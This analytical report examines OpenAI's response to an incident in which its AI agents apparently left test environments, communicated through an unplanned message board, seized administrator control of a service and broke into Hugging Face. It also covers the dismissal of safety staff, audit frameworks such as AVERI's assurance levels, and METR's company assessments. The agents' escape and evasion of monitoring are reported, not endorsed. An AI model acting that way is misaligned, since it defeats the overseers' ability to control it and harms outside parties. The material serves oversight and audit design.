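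The framework followed a separate incident on a German wiki. Earlier in September, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents were responsible. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about the incident for weeks and said nothing. If that is right, a better internal channel for warnings would not have been enough in that case, because the leaders already knew.

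### Hindsight and its limits

OpenAI's technical report says that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company's post from the same day says "should have" instead, and adds that weaknesses in how OpenAI responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. The post is more candid because it treats the missed warnings as a failure, not just a missed opportunity.

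Axios reported that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that the company's monitoring was inadequate and noted that OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week after it happened. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* compared the company's careful wording with the timeline and said that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the internet. Saying that OpenAI knew is fair as a judgement of the company's responsibility, but an audit finding worded that way would omit the most useful fact in the case, which is that one team knew and the company's leaders apparently didn't.

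Some of the decisions are easier to defend than others. In May the behaviour was new, and a single team had seen only part of it. The advice on 27 June is harder to defend, because responders had confirmed that agents were communicating and moving through the network in ways nobody had planned, and a company can usually rerun an evaluation that it stops. The restart on 7 July is the hardest to defend. The responders did not know about the message board, but they knew that something had taken administrator control of a service the agents used every day, and the tests still resumed within two days.

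Still, the on-call staff's advice in June may have been typical of how the company handled alerts. If they had investigated 50 similar alerts that year and stopped a run in 20 of them, the advice on 27 June would look like an honest mistake in a difficult case. If they had never stopped a run, the problem would be a habit of letting runs continue, and replacing the people on call that night wouldn't fix it. OpenAI hasn't published these figures, but an auditor could get them from the alert log in a day.

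No outside investigator has publicly examined these decisions. Forlini reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, to study the incident independently, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period begins on the day the tests resumed, so it leaves out the sighting in May, the advice in June and the response on 5 July. OpenAI wrote in August that it was still reviewing its own handling of the early signals. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did. Those records would help explain the break-in, but they wouldn't show why somebody thought the run could continue.

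State governments may get further. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and The Next Web reported that 15 states had told the company to preserve its documents. To judge the decisions, an investigator would need only the team's messages from late May, the ticket of 27 June, and any record of who approved the restart on 7 July.

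## Employee warnings and dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported on 29 September that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in at Hugging Face, saying they thought the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that, according to the two employees, the company took no extra precautions afterwards.

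The reporters saw the messages, so what the employees wrote is fairly certain. The claim that nothing changed depends on what the two knew, and another team might have tightened its monitoring without telling them.

Executives who reply that a deadline comes first have decided to accept a risk, although the Times wrote that the company ignored the pair. A company can legitimately accept a risk if whoever makes the decision has the authority and knows how large the risk is. The decision then belongs in the risk register, with a review date. An email reply creates no such entry, so nobody has to reconsider the decision when the models become more capable.

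OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes all security reports and concerns seriously and has dedicated internal channels for them, as 杨 reported in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). He also conceded that OpenAI needed to improve its practices faster. His reply is compatible with the employees' account, because a company can have a good reporting channel even if its executives never forward the warnings they receive.

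The warning looks accurate in hindsight, because OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the evaluations involved in the incident. Without knowing which tests the employees meant and what monitoring they wanted, it is harder to tell whether acting on the warning would have prevented the break-in.

The two employees also told the Times that staff had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company had reacted slowly or not at all. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said that some staff were questioning the company's security practices even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. These accounts may well be right, but reporters mostly hear from people whose warnings failed, because people whose concerns were addressed have little reason to contact them. Some warnings at OpenAI succeeded, including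 those that preceded the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. Estimating how often warnings succeed would require a record of all of them, including those that never became news.

### Warnings outside the official channel

Emailing an executive is quick, looks less like an accusation than a hotline report does, and may reach someone who can change the schedule. But an email has no case number or deadline, and it isn't counted in the reporting channel's statistics. If nobody passed the two emails to OpenAI's compliance team, which reviews escalated safety concerns, the only people who considered them may have been the executives who wanted the tests finished.

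California's SB 53 may protect a covered employee from retaliation if she emails a warning to her manager. But it requires her employer to keep directors informed only about reports made through the anonymous channel, so the board might never hear of her warning.

Official channels don't always work better than informal ones. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy risks, told the Times about a flaw that exposed ChatGPT users' private chats. His team reported it through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, but the report went unprocessed. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted friends at the company and its head of security, Dane Stuckey. Employees who see this will reasonably conclude that personal contacts work better than official channels.

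Employees can also get into trouble for giving an informal warning. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said that human resources had formally warned him for sharing a security memo with the board, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #8*. This is only Aschenbrenner's account, but staff should know whether they may write to the board.

The simplest remedy is to require any manager who hears a safety concern, by email or in conversation, to enter it in the official log within, say, two working days and send the case number to the person who raised it. An auditor could test this at OpenAI by looking for the two emails in the log. If they are there, the entries should show who assessed the emails, whether that person was also responsible for the release date, and what reasons the assessor recorded. Staff told the Times that Stuckey and OpenAI's president, Greg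 Brockman, made many of the everyday security decisions. If either of them also answered the emails, the auditor should ask who could have overruled him.

If the emails aren't in the log, other warnings are probably missing too. An auditor can estimate how many with a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose the log contains 40 safety concerns from the past year, and a search of executives' email and meeting notes finds 30, of which 12 are also in the log. The log then includes 40% of the concerns found in the search. If it includes the same share of all concerns, there were about 100. The log and the search together contain 58, so about 42 are in neither.

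The estimate of 100 concerns assumes that people who email executives are as likely as anyone else to use the official channel. If they email because they distrust that channel, few concerns will appear in both places and the estimate will be too high. Staff may also stop writing warnings down if they learn that somebody is reading their messages, so the auditor should do the reading and keep the names from management.

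### The dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

On 1 October, two days after the Times report, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Times had not named the employees who wrote the emails, so it is unclear whether any of them are among the three.

OpenAI said at the time that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

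On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The table gives their side, based on the letter and on their social media posts, which are quoted by Forlini and in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave them | Their answer |
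|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he made every effort to follow the policies as they then stood |
| Balesni | Helped investigate the incident; worked with other companies on commitments to keep models possible to monitor | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked secrets | He never shared the company's intellectual property, removed sensitive details and checked with his managers |
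| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough | She had accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes |

OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. It announced on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In a statement quoted in Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed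 with the researchers' recommendations and does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

OpenAI hasn't published the details of any violation. It may have good reasons, such as the privacy of its former employees, but outsiders can't judge an accusation without knowing what it is.

OpenAI says it had clear rules. The three reply that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was writing its policies as the work went along. They add that conduct that was normal in September seemed to have become grounds for dismissal by October.

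It is also unclear how far the dismissals concerned METR. Korbak says the only reason he heard concerned METR, but Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the three employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests some of it involved that work. METR declined to comment.

The three also deny leaking information about Astra's design to The Information, and complain of a rumour about a board-level memo that nobody at OpenAI had raised with them. On 23 October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still reported the disagreement over how staff may work with outside evaluators.

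### What the company's files could settle

Journalists work from public statements and private conversations, but an auditor could ask for the investigation file. It should show who requested the investigation, when and why. The auditor would then compare each alleged breach with the version of the policy in force at the time and check whether the company had sent that version to staff. The file should also show whether investigators put every allegation to the three employees before anyone decided to dismiss them, and whether the employees had criticized the person who made that decision.

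Some of the disputed facts are easy to check. IT tickets would show when Wang asked for her access to be removed, and the mail system would show how long she took to report the email she opened. The people who received Korbak's and Balesni's messages have their own copies, so the auditor needn't rely on copies OpenAI selects. METR shouldn't carry out this audit because it took part in the disputed conversations.

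The auditor needs comparable cases to find out whether the dismissals followed normal practice. Suppose that over the past three years the company found 20 other employees who had broken the same rules, dismissed four and warned the rest. If each of the three safety researchers had the same one-in-five chance of dismissal, the chance that all three would lose their jobs is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The auditor would need an explanation for such an unlikely result, but there might be a good one. The three might have done something more serious than the others, or one manager might have decided all three cases together, in which case the result is less unusual than the calculation suggests.

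The motive may still not be clear from the file. A manager who wants to get rid of a critic can wait for a real violation and follow the procedure perfectly, and a badly kept file may describe a violation that did happen. The auditor can establish whether the company applied its rules to these three as it does to everyone else, which is usually the best available evidence of motive.

Both sides also make claims about the effect on remaining staff. The three say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and the auditor could look for a drop in reporting. Suppose staff had filed about four safety reports a month for two years, then only five in the three months after the dismissals. At the old rate, the auditor would expect 12 reports in three months, and would see five or fewer about 2% of the time. Fear could explain the drop, but so could a pause in some of OpenAI's riskier work,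 which would have left staff with less to report.

Fear could also increase the number of reports if people who used to raise concerns openly in meetings turned to the anonymous hotline. The auditor should check whether the share of anonymous reports went up. In this case it would also help to count how many employees were in contact with METR each week before and after 1 October, and to measure how long METR waited for answers.

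### Protecting staff who work with auditors

An employee who helps outside assessors has to keep deciding what to share. Suppose an assessor asks why a test was allowed to continue, and the answer is in a chat thread that also describes the design of an unreleased model. If the employee sends the whole thread, he may break the confidentiality rules. If he summarises it, the assessor gets his version instead of the evidence. If he asks the legal department, the answer may arrive after the investigation has ended. Once a colleague has been dismissed over a choice like this, the employee is likely to share less, even if nobody at the company wants to obstruct the audit.

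This matters more when people already doubt that an audit was complete. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had raised the possibility that OpenAI limited the independent audit of the incident.

Developers have secrets to protect, and OpenAI has reason to worry about spying. In October, the company disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, AsiaOne reported. An employee who was free to share anything could also leak to a competitor and call it cooperation with an auditor.

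Ordinary whistleblower protections don't fit the problem well. The 2024 open letter by AI company staff, reproduced in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. That would help employees who have a danger to report, but Korbak says he was doing work OpenAI had assigned him when he talked to METR, not reporting a danger.

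Korbak and colleagues propose that OpenAI set out how employees may work with external safety organisations and publicly reaffirm that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company. They also want OpenAI to keep the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. This access would protect staff as well as improve audits, because assessors who can open the chat thread themselves don't need an employee to risk his job by sending it.

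A company could give each employee who works with an auditor a written mandate naming the people he may talk to and the kinds of records he may share without asking. The company couldn't later treat sharing within the mandate as misconduct, but it could still dismiss him for leaking anything else. If managers wanted to remove him during the audit or in the following year, a board committee would review the decision first, and the auditor could interview him.

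A mandate cannot anticipate every request, especially in an unprecedented investigation, so it should also name someone who must rule on doubtful cases in writing within one working day. If Korbak had received such rulings, he and OpenAI would now have much less to disagree about.

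## Outside compliance reviews and levels of assurance

A written mandate specifies what an employee may share with an outside auditor. The company and the auditor must still agree on what the auditor will check, how much the auditor will see and who will learn the result. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) examine these choices in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. In a compliance review, an outside party checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework.

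A more demanding proposal followed in January 2026, when the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank, launched with a paper calling for audits of whole companies. The same paper warned of abstraction errors and introduced the AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Miles Brundage and Noemi Dreksler worked on both proposals.

### Six choices in a compliance review

No existing type of firm has all the skills a reviewer needs. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) audited every company in the S&P 500 in 2017. They know how to test compliance and protect secrets but know little about frontier AI. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had never carried out a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote. Law firms are good at interviewing staff. Attorney-client privilege can protect their findings, but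 it can also keep those findings from everyone else. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest that an accounting firm lead the review and hire AI specialists, but if the team misses something, each firm can blame the other.

The next choice is what the reviewers may see, from organisation charts and board minutes up to staff messages and system logs. The reviewers then need a way to judge compliance. They could grade each promise as the company wrote it, but a company that promised to "solicit internal and external feedback" might then pass by sending a single email. The company can instead translate its promises into controls that a reviewer marks "yes" or "no". For example, a company that promises to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release might name two people to monitor the safety case, review the threats every quarter and hold a meeting after each release. Controls are easier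 to check, but the company can choose easy ones, and staff can hold every meeting without noticing that the safety case is out of date. A third method is to grade each process on a five-step scale of maturity. Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes beyond a compliance review, which only needs to separate compliance from non-compliance.

After a review, the company can publish nothing, announce that the review took place, or release a summary or a detailed report. It can also decide in advance whether a bad result will delay training or a release. A company that picks its own review date can wait until it expects to do well, and a fixed annual date gives staff time to fix problems beforehand. Holding reviews before major releases makes this preparation useful, because staff then follow the rules most carefully when the risk is highest.

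Homewood and colleagues combine these options into three versions:

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation organisation | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| Sources | Organisation charts, minutes and other high-level documents | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also internal messages, system logs and technical tests |
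| Judging compliance | Grade the framework as written | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
| Disclosure | Announce that a review took place | Publish the overall result; share a summary privately | Publish a summary; share detailed results privately |
| Effect of a bad result | No delay | Delay some actions until the company complies in a few key areas | The same, with more key areas |
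| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

They consider the first two versions within reach of leading developers. The minimalist version might help a company get used to outsiders, but it offers the public almost nothing. The company could announce that a famous accounting firm had reviewed its safety framework, even if the firm had read only high-level documents and the company kept the result private.

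The more ambitious version would be useful even to competitors, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's halt conditions depend partly on their rivals' safeguards. A rival's published review would help the two companies judge those safeguards, but only if the rival's framework required strong ones.

### Following a weak rule perfectly

Homewood and colleagues deliberately cover only compliance, which is whether a company does what its policy requires. They leave out adequacy, which is whether the policy, and the way the company carries it out, are good enough to control the risk.

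Suppose a developer promises to stop an evaluation when a severe alert cannot be dismissed. Last year its monitoring system raised 46 severe alerts. Staff dismissed 40 and stopped the evaluation in the other six cases. But the developer's handbook lets staff dismiss an alert if the model's behaviour is "expected in this type of test", and in 15 of the 40 dismissed cases the model had reached a system outside the test. A compliance reviewer would find no violation, but a reviewer assessing whether the promise is adequate would object that the handbook lets staff dismiss the events the promise should catch.

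A second developer might require staff to stop after any contact with an outside system, and its staff might fail to do so in two of 21 cases. That developer would get the worse compliance report despite being safer. If customers or regulators looked only at such reports, companies would have a reason to weaken their rules.

Compliance is still worth checking separately because auditors can usually reach a definite answer. Judging adequacy requires a standard. The AVERI paper recommends that auditors check both compliance and adequacy, but acknowledges that there are no agreed criteria for frontier AI that are detailed enough yet. Existing laws mostly require companies to have a safety policy without specifying how strict it must be.

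A compliance reviewer can still help others judge adequacy. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list every promise too vague to assess. In this case, she should also report how many alerts staff dismissed and on what grounds. A board would learn more from the figure of 15 real escapes than from the finding that the company had followed its handbook.

### From AAL-1 to AAL-4

AVERI promotes auditing and plans some pilot audits, but it works mainly on standards, tools and policy, as Brundage explained in *The Launch of AVERI*. Its funders include the insurance business AI Underwriting Company and current and former employees of frontier developers, though no donor provides most of its money. These ties don't discredit the scale, but it remains one advocate's proposal, not an established professional standard.

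The AVERI paper gives several reasons for auditing the organisation and not only a model. An auditor who examines only a model may overlook a riskier internal system, or approve a configuration that the company changes a week later. Safeguards that work separately can also fail in combination, for example if a monitor sends its alerts to a team that has no access to the stop command. And a company may protect its public product well but leave the underlying model weights exposed. The auditor therefore has to examine models and systems, computing hardware and governance together.

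The levels differ in how much the auditor sees, how long she has access, and how dishonest a company could be and still be caught. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | Resistance to deception | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | One system, tested from outside with its filters on and off; written statements, an organisation chart and interviews with key staff | Very little: the auditor largely takes the company's word | $300,000–600,000 |
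| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months or more | Deeper access to important systems; samples of logs, decision records, past incidents and interviews across departments | Can reveal carelessness and selective reporting, but not a sustained cover-up | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, including their weights; any process or decision; continuous access to internal messages about safety | Can reveal most concealment, unless the company tampers with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
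| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Also records that reveal tampering, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Designed to catch a determined and well-funded cheat | Several million dollars a year |

According to Lawfare's summary, an interview with Brundage covered the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running. A developer could similarly follow its stop rule only while auditors were watching. The two lower levels offer little protection against this because they depend on the company not trying to deceive anyone. AAL-4 draws on arms control, and the paper suggests that the United States and China might one day need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

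The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable. AAL-2 is a near-term goal for the leading developers. That group might include, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. The paper doesn't specify who should eventually need AAL-3 or AAL-4, but it calls for the leading companies to begin trials.

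The paper described AAL-1 as achievable when it was published, citing METR's review of an Anthropic risk report as one of the first examples. It projected that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026, and that heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by the end of that year. Homewood and colleagues' comprehensive review would roughly correspond to AAL-2, since it allows access to internal messages and logs but happens only once a year.

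### One claim at four levels

The claim about severe alerts shows what the extra access buys. Using Homewood and colleagues' method, the company would first translate it into controls such as these:

- The handbook defines "severe" and "dismiss".
- The monitor covers every evaluation in which a model uses tools.
- Somebody with the authority and access to stop an evaluation is on duty at all hours.
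- The evaluation pauses if nobody has dismissed the alert within 30 minutes.
- Whoever dismisses an alert records the reason, and a second person checks it.

The auditor then tests the controls. The findings below are invented.

| Level | What the auditor does | What she can conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Reads the handbook, interviews two responders and sees three incident files that the company selected | The company has a clear written rule, and the staff she met understand it | The company may have picked its three best files |
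| AAL-2 | Reads all 46 alert files and compares them with samples of the system logs | Staff stopped the evaluation in all six cases in which they could not dismiss a recorded alert | The monitor may not cover systems outside her sample |
| AAL-3 | Compares the monitor's coverage with the complete computing records and follows new alerts as they arrive | Staff follow the rule where the monitor runs, but 30 of last year's 900 evaluations ran without it | Somebody may have altered the computing records |
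| AAL-4 | Checks the records against evidence from the hardware and inspects data centres at short notice | Apart from those 30, no sizeable evaluation ran without the monitor, even if the company tried to hide one | The company may have used a method of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for this claim. At AAL-1 the auditor relies on interviews and on files that the company chose, so she learns mainly how the rule is designed. AAL-2 is the first level at which she has good evidence that staff stopped evaluations. At AAL-3 the audit also covers evaluations missing from the alert system.

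Even AAL-4 has two limits here. The auditor can be almost certain that the six stops last year succeeded, but with so few stops, the rule's failure rate could still be as high as 39%, by the same calculation as for the drills. And if she examines only compliance, she could establish beyond reasonable doubt that the company follows its rule even if the rule is bad. The level describes how much to trust a finding, so a finding that the safeguards are poor can also have a high assurance level.

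### Leaks

An outside auditor learns information that would be useful to a thief or a competitor. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. The count confirms that the danger is real, but it is little evidence about auditors in particular, because third parties also include suppliers and contractors.

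Most of the proposed precautions for protecting confidential material come from other industries. The company can vet the reviewers, record every file they open, give each of them only part of the material, and make them read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room or on a company laptop. Banks and cloud providers already use outside security auditors, as do some AI developers, including Anthropic, which holds an outside certification for information security. This is reasonable evidence that a developer can let auditors in, but auditors can certify information security without reading arguments about an unreleased model.

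According to the AVERI paper, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a system for evaluating a model without either side revealing its secrets, though only on small models not in commercial use. Such a system would help more with testing models than with auditing governance. An auditor who wants to know why someone dismissed an alert has to read the messages, which often contain the secrets. Supervised reading is probably the best available option for that work.

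### Too few auditors

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to auditing the largest developers. At the AVERI paper's lowest estimate, yearly AAL-2 audits of ten developers would cost $10 million in total, which is little for companies that spend billions on computing. Finding auditors is harder because many experts own shares in the companies they would audit, and the paper would bar them from leading those audits.

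Demand may also grow quickly. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported that the EU's code of practice asks developers of models with systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access, and that some people read the EU's rules as implying a need for independent auditors. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

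Homewood and colleagues propose combining firms with different skills. The AVERI paper adds accreditation for auditors, extra training for academics and legal protection for those who report honestly. Accounting firms routinely hire outside specialists, which is good evidence that such teams can function. But combining firms does not increase the number of experts. If every accounting firm hires the same few dozen people from the same evaluation organisations, ten audits will still take ten times as much of their time as one. Training would increase the supply, but neither proposal has evidence of how long it takes to prepare an academic to challenge a head of research.

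### False reassurance

A bad audit can be worse than none if it makes people less careful. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". In finance, Enron and Wirecard both had auditors and still collapsed in accounting scandals. The AVERI paper notes an "expectations gap" in finance, where the public believes that an audit rules out fraud but auditors promise much less.

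AAL-1, the paper's minimum level, may create such a gap. The paper calls AAL-1 assessments audits, though it acknowledges that they would not count as audits under some standards in other fields. A customer who reads that a developer "passed an independent audit" will probably not know that the auditor relied largely on what the company said. "Limited review" would be a more accurate name.

Homewood and colleagues point out that auditors also have a reason to be lenient, because they want to keep large clients, and that a company's staff may keep quiet because they fear retaliation or share in its success. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* objects that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, strong whistleblower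 protection and reviewers who sell the company no other services. The AVERI paper goes further by requiring, at AAL-3, that someone other than the company pay for the audit.

Research from outside AI supports some of this advice. Homewood and colleagues cite studies in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and an experiment in which internal auditors became less honest as a group when they shared the rewards. The AVERI paper cites evidence that financial audits improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings. These results probably apply to AI companies too, because they concern how people respond to scrutiny and money.

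The comparison with aviation is weaker. The AVERI paper draws on aviation's strong safety record and cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting companies certify themselves. The warning is sound, but the safety record doesn't show that voluntary AI audits would work. Aviation authorities can ground an aircraft, while a company that fails a voluntary review can carry on. Aircraft designs also change far more slowly than AI models.

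The AVERI paper recommends the most practical safeguard against false reassurance. Every audit report would state its scope, its assurance level and the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and a certification would lapse or go back for review when those conditions change. For the rule on severe alerts, that would happen if the company redefined "severe", let staff dismiss alerts on new grounds or moved its evaluations to a cluster the auditor had never seen.

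## METR's assessments inside AI companies

Between February and October 2026, the non-profit METR examined private information at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It first assessed the risks from AI agents that the four companies use internally. In the summer it investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, and from August to October it studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. These exercises are some of the best public evidence of what developers will show an outsider and on what conditions, although METR did not set out to audit internal risk management in any of them. METR takes no payment for this work, but companies give it free access to their models.

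### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March. METR assessed companies instead of individual models and designed the exercise to be repeatable at regular intervals. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, so an assessment at release can come too late.

Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's chain of thought. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report covering all four.

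METR had much stronger evidence about what the agents could do than about how staff used and monitored them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR judged the agents' abilities using six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, so it didn't have to rely on the companies' claims. For use and monitoring, it relied largely on what the companies told it, though a METR researcher did spend weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring software, in a project that an Anthropic employee had started separately.

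The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026) reported that METR also collected 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Some came from public documents and METR's own tests, and companies reported others privately. A private report at least shows that someone at the company noticed the incident and recorded it. But companies chose which incidents to share, and METR couldn't tell from those how many they had left out.

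METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR considered this a meaningful improvement over some earlier arrangements, which required it to submit its evaluation reports for approval. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, for information only, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

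However, any company could withdraw silently before it approved the release of its information. A company that disliked METR's private report could therefore have left without the public ever knowing it had taken part. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether METR also examined others that withdrew.

Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. In a redaction statement at the top of the report, it assures readers that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to those conclusions. This is useful because readers who can't see the missing evidence at least learn whether the assessor thinks it matters. But they have to trust METR's judgement, and METR admits that its need for good relations with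 the companies affected that judgement. It contested relatively few kinds of redaction, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A reader commented under METR's summary that the need for good relations is greater on METR's side.

### Anthropic's research speed and its risk report

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The assessment it published on 5 November was narrower, covering one company and one main question. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on model performance, training compute and staffing, along with employee surveys. The team interviewed about 15 employees but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

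METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The speedup estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and it falls to 1.4 times if METR includes other companies' models.

A doubling in the pace of AI progress is one of the two tests for a "highly capable" model in Anthropic's halt conditions, so METR was measuring something close to the trigger for a stop. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, describing her colleagues' work, as saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its acceleration threshold.

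METR also checked how Anthropic's August risk report described the same question, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report, which differed in how they described AI's effect on the speed of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic's public statement that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators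 implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but a threshold at 2 gives a company a reason to prefer the lower description. An auditor would ask who wrote the public sentence, whether that person had seen the private estimate, and whether the Responsible Scaling Officer or the board discussed the threshold before publication. METR's main conclusions are about the estimate rather than who decided how to present it.

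Comparing the redacted and unredacted versions of a risk report is a good audit method. Anthropic shared both drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which let METR see what would be withheld from the public. METR has also criticised Anthropic openly while depending on it for access. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

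### When most of the evidence is missing

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its broadest conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

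A reader can therefore see how much is missing, but can't check the reasoning. For example, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is what a sceptic would most want to read.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help competitors speed up theirs. That reason applies much less to risk management records. A competitor would learn almost nothing useful from who approved a restart or how many days the company took to answer a staff warning. Some risk register entries describe security weaknesses and would have to stay private, but a company that redacted most of an audit of its stop procedure would need a different justification.

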